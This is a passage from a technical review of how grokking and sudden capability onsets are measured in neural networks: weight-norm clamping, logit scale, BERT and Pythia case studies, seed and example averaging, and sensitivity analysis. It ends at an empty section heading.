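Each point on the L-shaped and U-shaped loss curves in *Omnigrok* comes from a separate training run. Liu and colleagues rescaled the network's weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen value, and recorded the training and test losses at the end. At small norms the network couldn't fit the training data, and both losses were high. At large norms it fitted the training data but did badly on the test data. Test loss was lowest in between, around a norm they call w_c.

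A network that starts with a large norm soon fits its training data, which leaves almost no training signal. From then on, weight decay is the main force on the weights. If it shrinks them by a fraction γ per step and nothing pushes back, a network with starting norm w₀ reaches w_c after

delay ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ

A network whose weight norm starts at twice w_c takes about 690 steps to reach w_c if γ is 0.001 and 6,900 if γ is 0.0001. Test accuracy therefore rises ten times later in the second case when plotted against steps, but rises at w_c in both cases when plotted against weight norm.

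Liu and colleagues tested this on a small teacher-student network whose initial weights were twice the usual size. The number of steps to 95% training accuracy didn't depend on weight decay, while the number to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it. The same relation held over about two orders of magnitude for a transformer learning addition modulo 113, although some seeds consistently took longer than others. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, a later paper, similarly finds that a network with weak weight decay first fits its data and then drifts towards solutions with smaller norms on a timescale of 1/(weight decay).

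The formula doesn't cover every case. A network that predicted a property of molecules also generalized late when its initial weights were three times the usual size, even without weight decay. Liu and colleagues infer that something else in the training process was regularizing it.

Double descent is an older example of how using the weight norm as the x-axis can change a curve's shape. As the number of weights in a model increases, test error can fall, rise and then fall again. Plotting the same results against the norm of the weights can produce a single U-shaped curve.

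### The norm at grokking in free training

In a June 2026 preprint, Truong and colleagues measured the norm at grokking much more precisely. Most of their experiments used a network with about 88,000 weights that learned addition modulo 59. They dated grokking to the first step with at least 90% test accuracy. With weight decay at 3, a tenfold change in learning rate changed the grokking step by a factor of seven, but the norm at that step varied by less than 1%, from 48.7 to 49.1. With weight decay at 1, the norm at grokking stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of sums used for training varied from 30% to 65%.

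The weight norm at grokking depends on the weight decay and the task. It fell from about 63 with weight decay at 0.3 to 55 at 1 and 49 at 3, and it rose from 42 for addition modulo 29 to 67 for addition modulo 97. A researcher using the norm to predict grokking would therefore have to measure it again for each task and weight decay.

The weight norm rises before it falls, so it also passes its grokking value during memorization. For addition modulo 59, the rule Truong and colleagues used to set the initial weights implies a starting norm of roughly 20. Dating the capability to when the norm first reached 55 would therefore place it within the first few hundred steps, thousands of steps too early.

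#### Why a stable norm is weaker evidence than it looks

The norm at grokking could be nearly constant even if the norm has nothing to do with grokking. Weight decay and the training loss eventually balance, so the norm levels off, and every late event then happens at about the same norm. For example, suppose the norm at step t is 50 + 50·exp(−t/1000), whether or not the network has grokked. The norm would be 50.3 for a network that groks at step 5,000 and 50.0 for one that groks at step 35,000, a difference of less than 1% despite a sevenfold difference in time.

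Some of the evidence fits this explanation. When weight decay changes, the observed norm moves in the direction that a balance point would, whereas a fixed threshold would not move. In the networks learning addition modulo 59, the norm fell only from 55.0 to 54.2 while test accuracy rose from 80% to 95%. Truong and colleagues take this stability as a sign that the norm marks a real internal state, but a slowly changing norm would look stable whether or not it marked such a state.

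#### A common norm across architectures

In their March 2026 preprint, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa looked for a common weight norm across different kinds of network. They trained networks on addition modulo 97 and divided each network's weight norm by the square root of its number of weights, which gives a typical weight size. The study includes five networks with layers 512 units wide. The first three are simple layered networks that differ in weight decay or in activation function, the nonlinear function applied inside each layer. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and GELU is a smoother version.

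| Network | Weight decay | Delay between memorizing and grokking (steps) | Typical weight size at grokking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GELU | 0.0005 | 54,000 | 0.0236 |
| GELU | 0.001 | 26,000 | 0.0225 |
| ReLU | 0.0005 | 180,000 | 0.0219 |
| Transformer | 1 | 58,000 | 0.0254 |
| Transformer | 5 | 12,000 | 0.0160 |

Manir and Rupa emphasize that the ReLU network took 6.9 times as long to grok as a GELU network but did so at nearly the same norm. They conclude that the activation function affects how fast the norm falls, not the norm at which the network generalizes. But the two networks also had different weight decay. When both used a weight decay of 0.0005, the ReLU network took 3.3 times as long.

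The norms also agree only loosely. Those of the two transformers differ by a factor of 1.6, and the standard deviation across the five networks is 14.5% of the mean. Each row is a single run, even though Manir and Rupa found elsewhere in the paper that delays vary a lot between seeds. They also report that grokking came near the bottom of the norm's decline, where the levelling-off explanation applies.

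#### Norm relative to its value at memorization

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, instead used a relative measure, the norm at grokking divided by the norm at memorization. This ratio was below 1 in all 14 runs that had a clear delay, with a median of 0.42 and the middle half of runs between 0.31 and 0.54. That range makes it difficult to date grokking from the norm. With a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay of 1 and no opposing force, the norm would reach 0.54 of its starting value after about 620 steps and 0.31 after about 1,170.

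A network's weight norm at memorization did not predict when it would grok (the rank correlation was 0.06). Networks whose norm fell faster grokked sooner, which suggests that the rate of shrinkage matters more than the norm at memorization.

Kataria also fitted the grokking step to 297 runs on two modular arithmetic tasks:

grokking step ∝ width^(−0.27) · data^(−2.04) · (learning rate)^(−0.50) · (weight decay)^(−0.64)

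where data is the share of all possible equations used for training. If weight decay shrank the weights unopposed, the last two exponents would both be close to −1. Instead, doubling the weight decay shortens the time to grokking by about 36%, not by half, so the simple formula from *Omnigrok* overstates its effect here.

By the same formula, going from 128 to 512 units per layer cuts the number of steps by 31%. But compute per step grows roughly with the square of the width, so total compute rises about elevenfold. The width exponent is uncertain because it comes from only three widths.

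### Holding the norm fixed

We can't tell from unmodified runs whether the falling norm affects grokking or merely accompanies it. Truong and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with the same initial weights and data, but from an early point they rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. They call this a clamp. In the table, the natural norm is 54.6, the norm at which the unclamped network grokked, and each time listed is the median of 16 seeds.

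| Norm held at | Multiple of natural norm | Grokking step, learning rate 0.001 | Grokking step, learning rate 0.008 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The network grokked at whatever norm it was held at, so there is no norm it has to reach first. But a higher norm made it wait much longer. A finer sweep from 0.85 to 1.25 times the natural norm fitted

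grokking step ∝ exp(7.64 · ρ)

where ρ is the multiple of the natural norm. Raising ρ by 0.1 roughly doubles the time to grokking. Networks that learned addition with four different moduli shared almost the same exponent.

The weight norm can't serve as an x-axis for a run that clamps it, because it stays constant. Every checkpoint lies on one vertical line, while test accuracy climbs from chance to over 90%. All of that improvement must come from changes in the weight vector's direction, which the norm doesn't measure.

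The clamp result is also relevant to the curves in *Omnigrok*, where each point came from training at a fixed norm. If a network with a large norm generalizes late rather than never, its final test loss depends on how long it trains. Longer training could therefore lower the right-hand side of the U, at least on modular addition.

#### When a deadline looks like prevention

At 1.30 times the natural norm and a learning rate of 0.001, no seed grokked before step 20,000. Truong and colleagues had used a 20,000-step limit in earlier work and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. With a 30,000-step limit and the same accuracy threshold, at least 12 of the 16 seeds grokked, at about step 28,000.

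#### Ruling out other causes of the delay

When Truong and colleagues held the norm at its natural value by rescaling the weights thousands of times, the network grokked at about the usual time, which suggests that the rescaling itself did not much disturb training. Changing the norm only once had little effect, because the norm then drifted back. The grokking time varied by a factor of only 1.2 across one-off changes from 0.70 to 1.30 times the natural norm.

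A low norm could also speed up grokking because it acts like stronger weight decay. Truong and colleagues accept this, and their low-norm runs matched free runs with stronger weight decay in both norm and grokking time. They argue that the long delays at high norms are different, because weight decay can't keep a network at such a norm. But their comparison covered only weight decay from 1 to 8. Their other free runs, with weight decay at 0.3, grokked at a norm of about 63, which matches the clamp at 1.15 times the natural norm. So only the highest clamped norm, 71.0, is above every free run they report for this task.

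They don't make this argument for sparse parity, where weaker weight decay alone could produce the high-norm states and the clamp added nothing. A fourfold change in learning rate changed the grokking time fourfold, but the norm at grokking still changed by only about 3%. That norm did vary with the amount of training data.

### Logit scale

A larger norm also changes the network's outputs. The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The network with 88,000 weights applies three weight matrices in succession, so scaling up each matrix by 15% multiplies the logits by roughly 1.15³, or 1.52.

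Larger logits make the network more confident without changing which answer it ranks first. With two possible answers, a logit gap of 2 in favour of the right one gives it a probability of 88%, and doubling the gap raises this to 98%. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for such tasks, the training signal on each logit is proportional to the remaining error, so it falls from 0.12 to 0.018. A network that is already very confident about its training examples therefore gets only a weak signal to move towards a better solution.

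Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated the two effects by dividing the logits by a fixed number, called a temperature, before computing the loss. The temperature isn't one of the weights, so it can lower the logit scale while the clamp keeps the norm the same. For addition modulo 59, the medians over 12 seeds were:

| Norm held at | Temperature | Logit scale at grokking | Grokking step |
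| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 × natural | 1.0 | 23.9 | 3,675 |
| 1.15 × natural | 1.0 | 34.3 | 12,600 |
| 1.15 × natural | 1.3 | 26.5 | 6,825 |
| 1.15 × natural | 1.5 | 23.1 | 4,700 |
| 1.15 × natural | 1.7 | 20.9 | 3,450 |

Interpolating between the rows suggests that a network with the higher norm but the original logit scale of 23.9 would grok at about step 5,200. Restoring the logit scale therefore removes 83% of the delay that the higher norm caused. For addition modulo 97, it removes 89%. The temperature hardly affected memorization, which always took between 175 and 250 steps, so it doesn't make all learning faster.

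Across twelve combinations of norm and temperature, the logit scale alone explained 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the grokking time. Adding the norm improved this by only one or two percentage points. However, Truong measured the logit scale at the grokking step, so this relationship can't predict when a run will grok, and the logit scale isn't a ready-made replacement for the x-axis.

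The effect of weight norm on grokking also depends on the loss function. With squared error, the target values fix the size of the outputs, and changing the temperature barely affected the logit scale. Raising the norm by 15% still delayed grokking, but by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 instead of 3.4. Truong doesn't identify the cause.

#### A problem with the longest delays

When logits are very large, the computer can round the probability of the right answer to exactly 1, and that training example then contributes no signal. Truong reran two of the high-norm cases with 64-bit numbers, which round far less than the usual 32-bit ones. At 1.15 times the natural norm, the grokking times agreed. At 1.25 times, the 32-bit network grokked at about step 25,400, with 31% of its training examples rounded this way, while the 64-bit network had not grokked by step 60,000.

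The earlier clamp experiments used the same kind of network, and their longest delays come from norms at least this high. If those runs used 32-bit numbers too, the true delays may be much longer than reported, and the exponential formula may fail above about 1.15. It also becomes uncertain again whether a high enough norm prevents grokking or only postpones it, and neither a 20,000-step run nor a 60,000-step run can show which.

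Both papers are preprints about small networks on toy tasks. Truong is an author of both, so the second is not an independent replication of the clamp experiment.

### Why layer normalization breaks the measure

Most large language models contain normalization layers, which rescale the network's internal values. Layer normalization takes the values for one token, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Both (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Making the weights just before such a layer ten times larger therefore raises the total weight norm without changing the function the network computes.

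Truong and colleagues saw the effect in a one-layer attention model. With layer normalization, the total norm at grokking was no longer stable, varying by about 15% when they changed the share of sums used for training. The norm of the unembedding, the final matrix that produces the logits, varied by only 3% to 5%. No normalization layer comes after the unembedding, so its size still affects the logits.

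Holding the unembedding norm above its natural value delayed grokking by at most a factor of about two, and holding other groups of weights high had a similar effect. When Truong and colleagues removed layer normalization, the total norm again had a large effect. The median grokking step rose from 718 with the norm at 0.85 times its natural value to 73,966 at 1.15 times, about a hundredfold increase.

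For a network with normalization layers, a plot against total weight norm can stretch or shrink for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. The unembedding norm is a better x-axis, but the evidence for this comes from a single small architecture.

### Is the norm a cause?

Several researchers have made networks grok while the norm was rising. Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, took the handwritten-digit experiment from *Omnigrok* and changed the loss to reward larger weights:

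new loss = old loss − δ · (sum of squared weights)

with δ set to a very small number. The norm kept growing, and the network still generalized long after fitting its 1,000 training images. Golechha concludes that the norm is correlated with grokking but doesn't cause it. A different measure, based on how the sizes of the weights are spread, fell sharply at generalization whether the norm was rising or falling.

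*When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same pattern in modular addition and subtraction, the standard setting for grokking. Networks trained without weight decay still grokked, even though their weight norm rose throughout training. On a norm axis, such a run moves from left to right, while a run with weight decay eventually moves from right to left. We have no reason to expect the two to generalize at the same norm.

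Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, explain why a falling norm isn't essential. Weight decay is one of many ways to favour some solutions over others. Another is to penalize the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which favours solutions with many zeros. They prove that, under certain conditions, training first fits the data and then moves towards whatever the penalty favours, which takes a number of steps proportional to

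1 / (learning rate × strength of the penalty)

If the solution favoured by the regularizer generalizes, the result is grokking. In experiments on addition modulo 97, an absolute-value penalty produced grokking while the ordinary weight norm increased. A low norm also does not guarantee a correct solution. When the task was to recover a list of numbers that were mostly zero, weight decay alone caused a sudden change in test error, but the model had not found the right answer.

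These experiments show that grokking doesn't require a falling norm. They leave open whether the norm affects timing, because none of them compares otherwise identical runs held at different norms. Clamping the norm allows that comparison, and in the clamped runs the norm clearly changes when grokking happens. Truong and colleagues limit their causal claim to networks in which the norm sets the scale of the output. Even in those networks, the temperature experiment suggests that most of the effect under cross-entropy passes through the logits.

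Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, propose a different driver, the effective learning rate, which is the size of an update relative to the size of the weights. An update of length 0.1 turns a weight vector of length 50 twice as far as it turns a weight vector of length 100. They found that raising the effective learning rate helps networks learn new features and improves generalization in several settings, including grokking. This could explain part of the clamp result, since holding the norm high also makes every update smaller relative to the weights.

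The effective learning rate can't explain all of the delay. From the first row of the clamp table to the last, the norm increases by a factor of 1.53. If the learning rate also rises from 0.001 to 0.008, the effective learning rate is about five times higher, assuming that update length is proportional to the learning rate. The network should then grok sooner, but it took 16,893 steps instead of 1,492.

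Spectral entropy, a measure of how widely a spectrum is spread out, is another candidate. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), a preprint that also controlled the norm experimentally, identifies a fall in spectral entropy as a more direct driver of the delay than growth in the norm.

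## Jumps that remain under continuous metrics and other x-axes

Changing the metric or x-axis can smooth out a jump, but some jumps remain after both changes. Chen and colleagues tried both on the same training runs when they studied how BERT learns grammar.

### Grammar in BERT

During training, BERT predicts a hidden 15% of the tokens in a text from the words on both sides. Chen and colleagues trained three copies with different seeds on books and Wikipedia. They planned runs of a million steps but analysed only the first 300,000 because some runs later became numerically unstable.

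The researchers tracked one score for the model's internal workings and one for its behaviour. The internal score is based on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much the model draws on each other word when it processes a given word. Some heads come to focus on grammatically linked words, such as "ugly" and "nests" in "builds ugly nests". For each type of grammatical link, the researchers picked the best head and counted how often it put its largest weight on the correct word. The behavioural score comes from BLiMP, a test with 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a point when it rates the grammatical sentence as more probable.

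In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention score spiked at the start of this drop, at what Chen and colleagues call the structure onset, and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply later in the drop, at what they call the capabilities onset. They dated both onsets with their break-point rule.

Both scores contain a threshold, since a head's largest weight either falls on the correct word or doesn't, and a sentence pair is either right or wrong. The researchers therefore replaced the attention score with the average weight on the correct word, and BLiMP accuracy with

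p(grammatical) / (p(grammatical) + p(ungrammatical))

Both jumps remained. The loss had no threshold to begin with.

The jumps also remained on the weight-norm, distance and path-length axes. In BERT the weight norm rises throughout training, so the curve doesn't fold back as it can in grokking. The weight norm is still a demanding test because it starts to rise faster at the capabilities onset. This spreads the later checkpoints further apart, which should make the take-off in grammar look gentler, but the take-off was still visible.

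#### What the test leaves open

Path length is the weakest of the three axes because it is only approximated from saved checkpoints. If the weights moved less directly between checkpoints during the jump than at other times, the true path would be longer there and the curve would look more gradual. The paper's formulas also take the square root of each distance, possibly because of a misprint, although its text describes ordinary distances. Square roots would change the spacing of the checkpoints but not their order.

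Chen and colleagues checked whether a jump appears on each x-axis, but they don't report how much its timing shifts, and the break-point rule can give a different checkpoint when the x-axis changes. They also mostly changed either the metric or the x-axis, not both. Their plots against norm, distance and path length use the original thresholded scores for attention and grammar, so only the drop in loss was shown to remain under a continuous metric and a different x-axis together.

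The jump also appears in five other publicly released BERT runs with intermediate checkpoints. By step 20,000, the attention score had spiked and levelled off, and grammar seemed to have improved too, but the checkpoints were too far apart to date the changes precisely or show which came first. Chen and colleagues add that abrupt changes may partly result from poor training settings, and that a better architecture or optimizer might remove them.

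#### Changing the attention heads during training

Plots alone can't show whether the attention heads had anything to do with the grammar scores. To test this, the researchers added a term to the loss:

new loss = prediction loss + λ · (attention between grammatical neighbours)

A positive λ discourages the model from forming these heads, and a negative λ encourages it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

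| Training | Prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Grammatical attention encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

When Chen and colleagues discouraged these heads throughout training, neither onset appeared clearly. When they discouraged the heads for only a limited time, the structure onset shifted, and the capabilities onset still came after it. Because moving one onset moved the other, this is better evidence for a real change in the model than any choice of axes could provide.

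They conclude that the heads are necessary for complex grammar, which is a little too strong. Guessing scores 50% on BLiMP, so a model that scores 67% without the heads has learned some grammar in another way. Across 25 public BERT runs, models with higher attention scores weren't better at grammar. The heads may have to reach a certain level before grammar improves, with no benefit beyond that.

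The discouraged runs also show that dating a capability from the loss alone is risky. Their loss had its own sharp bend at about step 6,000, but the grammar jump never followed. Something else had improved, apparently the models' use of words far from the blank.

### The probability of the next token in Pythia

Baherwani and colleagues found similar jumps in Pythia models, which predict the next token instead of filling in blanks. They examined four skills: copying a string, repeating a word from earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people receives something. In the runs they plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints.

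Probability is a continuous metric, but it can rise late and steeply even if the underlying improvement is steady. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), help to rule out steady improvement as the explanation for a jump. Suppose the probability goes from 1% to 80% within 1,000 steps. The log-odds then rise from −4.6 to 1.4, a gain of 6. A model that starts by giving 50,000 tokens equal probability has log-odds of −10.8, so if it gained 6 every 1,000 steps, it would reach 80% after about 2,000 steps. If the jump comes at step 20,000 instead, the log-odds must have risen faster during the jump than before it.

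Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart to show whether such a jump took one step or several hundred. A different x-axis could move two checkpoints further apart on the plot, but it couldn't add scores between them.

#### Moving attention patterns to an earlier checkpoint

To find out what changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that answered correctly with the one before it. The output of an attention head is

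output = S · V

where S holds the attention weights and V holds the information that the head can pass on from each token. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the prompt but replaced S, in selected heads, with the weights from the later checkpoint. They left V and the rest of the earlier model unchanged.

Replacing 16 heads in the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the later one's performance. In the copying task, some of these heads had learned to look at the previous token and others to find the token to copy, and the model needed both kinds. Before the onset, the model evidently already had the other components it needed for the task, and its attention patterns were limiting its performance. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers selected the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt.

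Copying emerged at different times for different prompts, yet the prompts relied on some of the same heads. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of 16 heads for two prompts overlapped by 23% on average, with a range of 7% to 46% across seeds, compared with about 5% by chance. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model may learn how to copy at one point in training and when to copy at other points. If so, a test with many prompts would show a gradual rise even though the copying mechanism formed quickly.

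They also trained small transformers on a task where they knew the correct attention pattern. The input was a string of 16 bits, and each output bit depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd number of 1s. The total loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped each time the model learned which input bits mattered for one more output bit. Adding a bias towards the correct attention pattern removed the plateaus, and the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

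This is strong evidence that learning where to attend can cause a jump, but it covers only simple skills, and the Pythia models had at most 410 million parameters. The paper leaves open whether larger models acquire more complex skills in the same way.

### Differences between seeds

Pythia runs with different seeds acquired the same skill at widely different steps, and averaging such runs can hide their jumps. In an invented example, nine of ten runs each jump from 0 to 100% at a single step, and the tenth never does. The jumps occur at steps 12,000, 18,000, 23,000, 27,000, 31,000, 34,000, 40,000, 52,000 and 75,000.

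| Step | Runs with the skill | Mean score | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 20,000 | 2 | 20% | 0% |
| 30,000 | 4 | 40% | 0% |
| 40,000 | 7 | 70% | 100% |
| 60,000 | 8 | 80% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 9 | 90% | 100% |

The mean takes 63,000 steps to climb from 10% to 90%, although each run always scores either 0% or 100%. At step 30,000, the mean is 40% because four of the ten models score 100% and the other six score 0%. The median does jump, but the step at which it jumps is a poor guide to when a run learns the skill if that run learns it at step 12,000 or 75,000.

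Zhao and colleagues studied this pattern across model sizes instead of training steps. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes the results were bimodal, with one cluster of runs that could handle the longer sums and another of runs that mostly couldn't. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from low to high accuracy, while the mean rose more gradually.

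The share of successful runs and their average score also changed gradually, except from two layers to three, where success first became possible. Real capacity limits can therefore exist at model sizes well below the one where a typical run succeeds.

Exact match could have created the two clusters by magnifying small differences in per-token accuracy, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous error measure:

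error = average over sums of the highest loss on any token in the answer

The runs still formed two clusters, so the threshold wasn't solely responsible.

However, the limit of 30,000 training steps could be partly responsible, because some of the failed runs may only have needed more time. All the runs had converged on sums of the lengths used in training, but grokking shows that this doesn't rule out later progress on sums of other lengths.

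#### Seeds in a larger model

Training a large model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, an open model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values, using 80 different seeds, and trained each copy on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions.

With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies scored near zero. With 10%, one group of copies stayed near zero and the other scored at least 25%, which is chance level. With more than 20%, every copy scored around chance or better. A model with 1.5 billion parameters already did so at 10%.

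Guessing among the four options would score well above zero, so the failing copies, which scored near zero, hadn't learned to reply with one of them. The split between the two groups therefore mainly reflects whether a copy learned the answer format, and is less informative about when a model acquires the knowledge that MMLU is meant to test.

The groups stayed separate when performance was measured by loss on the MMLU answers instead of accuracy. Loss also revealed further clusters among weak models whose accuracies were all near zero. But the ordinary training losses of the 80 seeds formed a single smooth cluster, so a developer who compared only those losses couldn't tell that the models differed.

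#### When averaging seeds doesn't smooth a jump

The mean rises gradually only if the runs jump at different points. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model that uses the sentence structure moves the main verb to the front, producing "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that has learned a simpler rule moves the first verb instead.

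The researchers varied how much of the training data favoured the structural rule. When that share reached 10%, mean accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80%, because most of the 80 seeds switched rules at the same point. Some seeds still scored zero, which the mean does not show.

An average across runs can also fall while the successful runs keep improving. In a counting task, mean accuracy first dropped and then recovered as the researchers widened the network. It dropped because a smaller share of runs succeeded. Among runs that scored above 50%, average accuracy rose throughout.

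### Averages over examples

A smooth curve from a single run can also conceal jumps, because the loss and benchmark scores are averages over many examples. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this to reconcile smooth scaling laws with sudden abilities. It proposes that a model's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, called quanta, and that models learn the most frequently used pieces first. If the frequencies follow a power law, the total loss does too.

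Suppose that examples need skill number k with a frequency proportional to k^(−1−α), and that every example whose skill is missing costs the same extra loss. After the model has learned n skills, the remaining extra loss is proportional to

(n+1)^(−1−α) + (n+2)^(−1−α) + … ≈ n^(−α) / α

With α = 1, about 5.8% of the original extra loss remains after the model has learned 10 skills, and 0.6% after 100. Learning the 101st skill removes only about 1% of what remains. The model could go from always failing at that skill to fully mastering it between two checkpoints, and the loss curve would hardly change.

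The bit-string task is a small version of this. With 16 output bits, the separate drops are easy to see, but with thousands of skills of different frequencies, the drops would blur together.

Michaud and colleagues developed the theory for growing models and data sets. The same sum applies within a training run if the model learns its skills in order of frequency. Their evidence from language models is tentative. They used the models' gradients to sort behaviour into skills, whose frequencies roughly followed the power law the theory predicts. They identified continuing a numbered list as one of the skills in Pythia, and Baherwani and colleagues later confirmed that Pythia models learn it abruptly.

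*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) reaches a similar power law from a different starting point. It treats each better method of solving a task as lying behind a barrier that training has to cross, and assumes that the heights of these barriers follow an exponential distribution. If the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, then

share of waits longer than t ∝ t^(−c)

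for some constant c. Most skills would arrive early, with a long tail of late ones, and their average would again look smooth.

A smooth loss curve can't confirm either theory, because gradual learning would also produce one. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law for subtasks from first principles, which supports part of the quantization model. But it suggests that networks learn these subtasks gradually and in parallel rather than one at a time. Researchers have to measure each skill separately to tell which is right, and the answer may differ between skills.

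#### Looking for jumps beneath a smooth loss

The BERT runs without grammatical attention heads are one direct example. After the early bend, their loss on ordinary text declined smoothly. Chen and colleagues also tested them on short fragments of text with one word missing. Performance improved suddenly for the longest fragments first, then for progressively shorter ones. In the ordinary BERT runs, performance seemed to improve for all lengths at once, but this may only be because the checkpoints were further apart at that stage.

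Choosing the right examples isn't always enough, because predicting a single word can draw on several skills. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore split up the loss on each example. For a small change in the weights,

change in loss ≈ sum over directions of (slope in that direction × distance moved in it)

If movement in one direction lowers an example's loss by 0.3 and movement in another raises it by 0.3, the total loss stays the same. Kangaslahti and colleagues tracked each direction's contribution to the loss and grouped examples whose contributions changed together.

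Some groups corresponded to recognizable grammatical patterns. In one, the next word after a sentence's first clause was "to" or "from", and the loss along one direction fell suddenly. Loss moved in opposite directions for other groups, falling for noun phrases that rename the noun before them while rising, usually by less, for similar-looking phrases such as items in a list. When the researchers grouped examples by total loss instead, they found sudden changes only very early in training.

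These jumps are less directly tied to the model's behaviour than those in BLiMP or Pythia, since the total loss on the same examples was smooth. A user who tested the model on those examples might notice no sudden improvement. Searching many directions and groups also makes it more likely that some curves will look sudden by chance, although chance wouldn't explain why the groups make grammatical sense.

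Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, also report a jump that the loss doesn't show, but their evidence is much weaker. They trained one 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare letter by letter, and saw sudden changes in word length and in the number of correctly spelled words. They stress that the jump is visible on a linear step axis, but a linear axis can exaggerate an early rise. Counting correctly spelled words is also a form of exact match, so a steady improvement in spelling could produce a late jump.

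#### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, offer a different reason why an average can stay flat. They compared 56 language models on multiple-choice tests, including 14,042 MMLU questions, and sorted the questions by difficulty. Their continuous score is

score = −(1 − share of correct option)²

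where the share is the probability of the correct option after rescaling across the available options. A perfect answer scores 0, and an even spread over four options scores −0.56.

As training compute increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again. The early changes roughly cancelled, so the overall score stayed flat. For example, if the correct option's share goes from 25% to 35% on easy questions and from 25% to 16% on hard ones, the average over equal numbers of each barely changes. The overall score began to rise sharply at about the point where scores on the easy questions began their second rise.

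One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave 29% to an answer that would be right without the word "doesn't" and 18% to the correct one. A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation will do worse than one that guesses. Wu and Lo suggest that this kind of partial understanding explains the early decline on hard questions.

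The sorting method could also explain some of this pattern. Wu and Lo ranked the questions by the average score of the models below the take-off point, then plotted those same models. Suppose these models know nothing about the questions but share a growing preference for option A. Their scores will rise on questions where A is correct and fall on the others. The first group will then rank as easy and the second as hard, and their scores will move apart without any model learning anything. This can't explain why both groups improve after the take-off, but it makes the early cancellation harder to interpret. Ranking the questions with one set of models and plotting another would help separate the two explanations, especially if the two sets had different preferences.

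Wu and Lo also forecast the take-off by fitting separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the take-off, then averaging the curves and converting the result to accuracy. This predicted the later rise better than fitting a single S-curve to accuracy. But they chose which models to leave out after locating the take-off by eye in the full results, so the forecast drew partly on the results it was meant to predict. They also compared different models, so their results don't show whether easy and hard questions cancel in the same way during a single training run.

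## Testing an onset claim with a sensitivity analysis

An onset date is more convincing if it doesn't depend on one way of analyzing the curve. A sensitivity analysis checks this by recomputing the onset under every reasonable combination of analysis choices. Social scientists call this a multiverse analysis, a term that *IPMAN* (2026) traces to a 2016 paper by Steegen and colleagues. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) brought the method to machine learning and found that claims about which optimizer works best depended heavily on the learning rate.

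### The procedure

1. Write down the claim, including the skill, the test questions and what is supposed to have happened.
2. List the choices that the claim leaves open, such as the metric, threshold, x-axis, detection rule and seed. For each one, keep only the options that someone could defend.
3. Compute the onset for every combination. If a run ends before the model reaches a threshold, record the onset as later than the last checkpoint instead of dropping it.
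4. Report the earliest and latest onsets next to the preferred one.
5. Vary each choice with the others held fixed, and report the latest onset divided by the earliest.

The claim being tested rules out many of the choices a sensitivity analysis could vary. If the claim is about five-token answers, the answer length has to stay fixed. On a four-option test, a 10% threshold isn't defensible, because guessing scores 25%. The prompt can usually be varied. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends comparing prompts with worked examples, prompts with only instructions, and prompts with neither, since the examples may supply part of the skill.

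Testing every combination matters because choices can interact. In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, for example, the effect of batch size on generalization depended on the learning rate. A researcher who varied only one of them could have missed the interaction.

Large grids need a compact display. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) shows 960 combinations as specification curves, which plot the results in order of size and mark the options used for each. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) plots each result as a multiple of the published result and marks only the three choices that most often overturn the published result. The same chart would work for onsets, with each onset divided by the headline onset.

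### A worked grid

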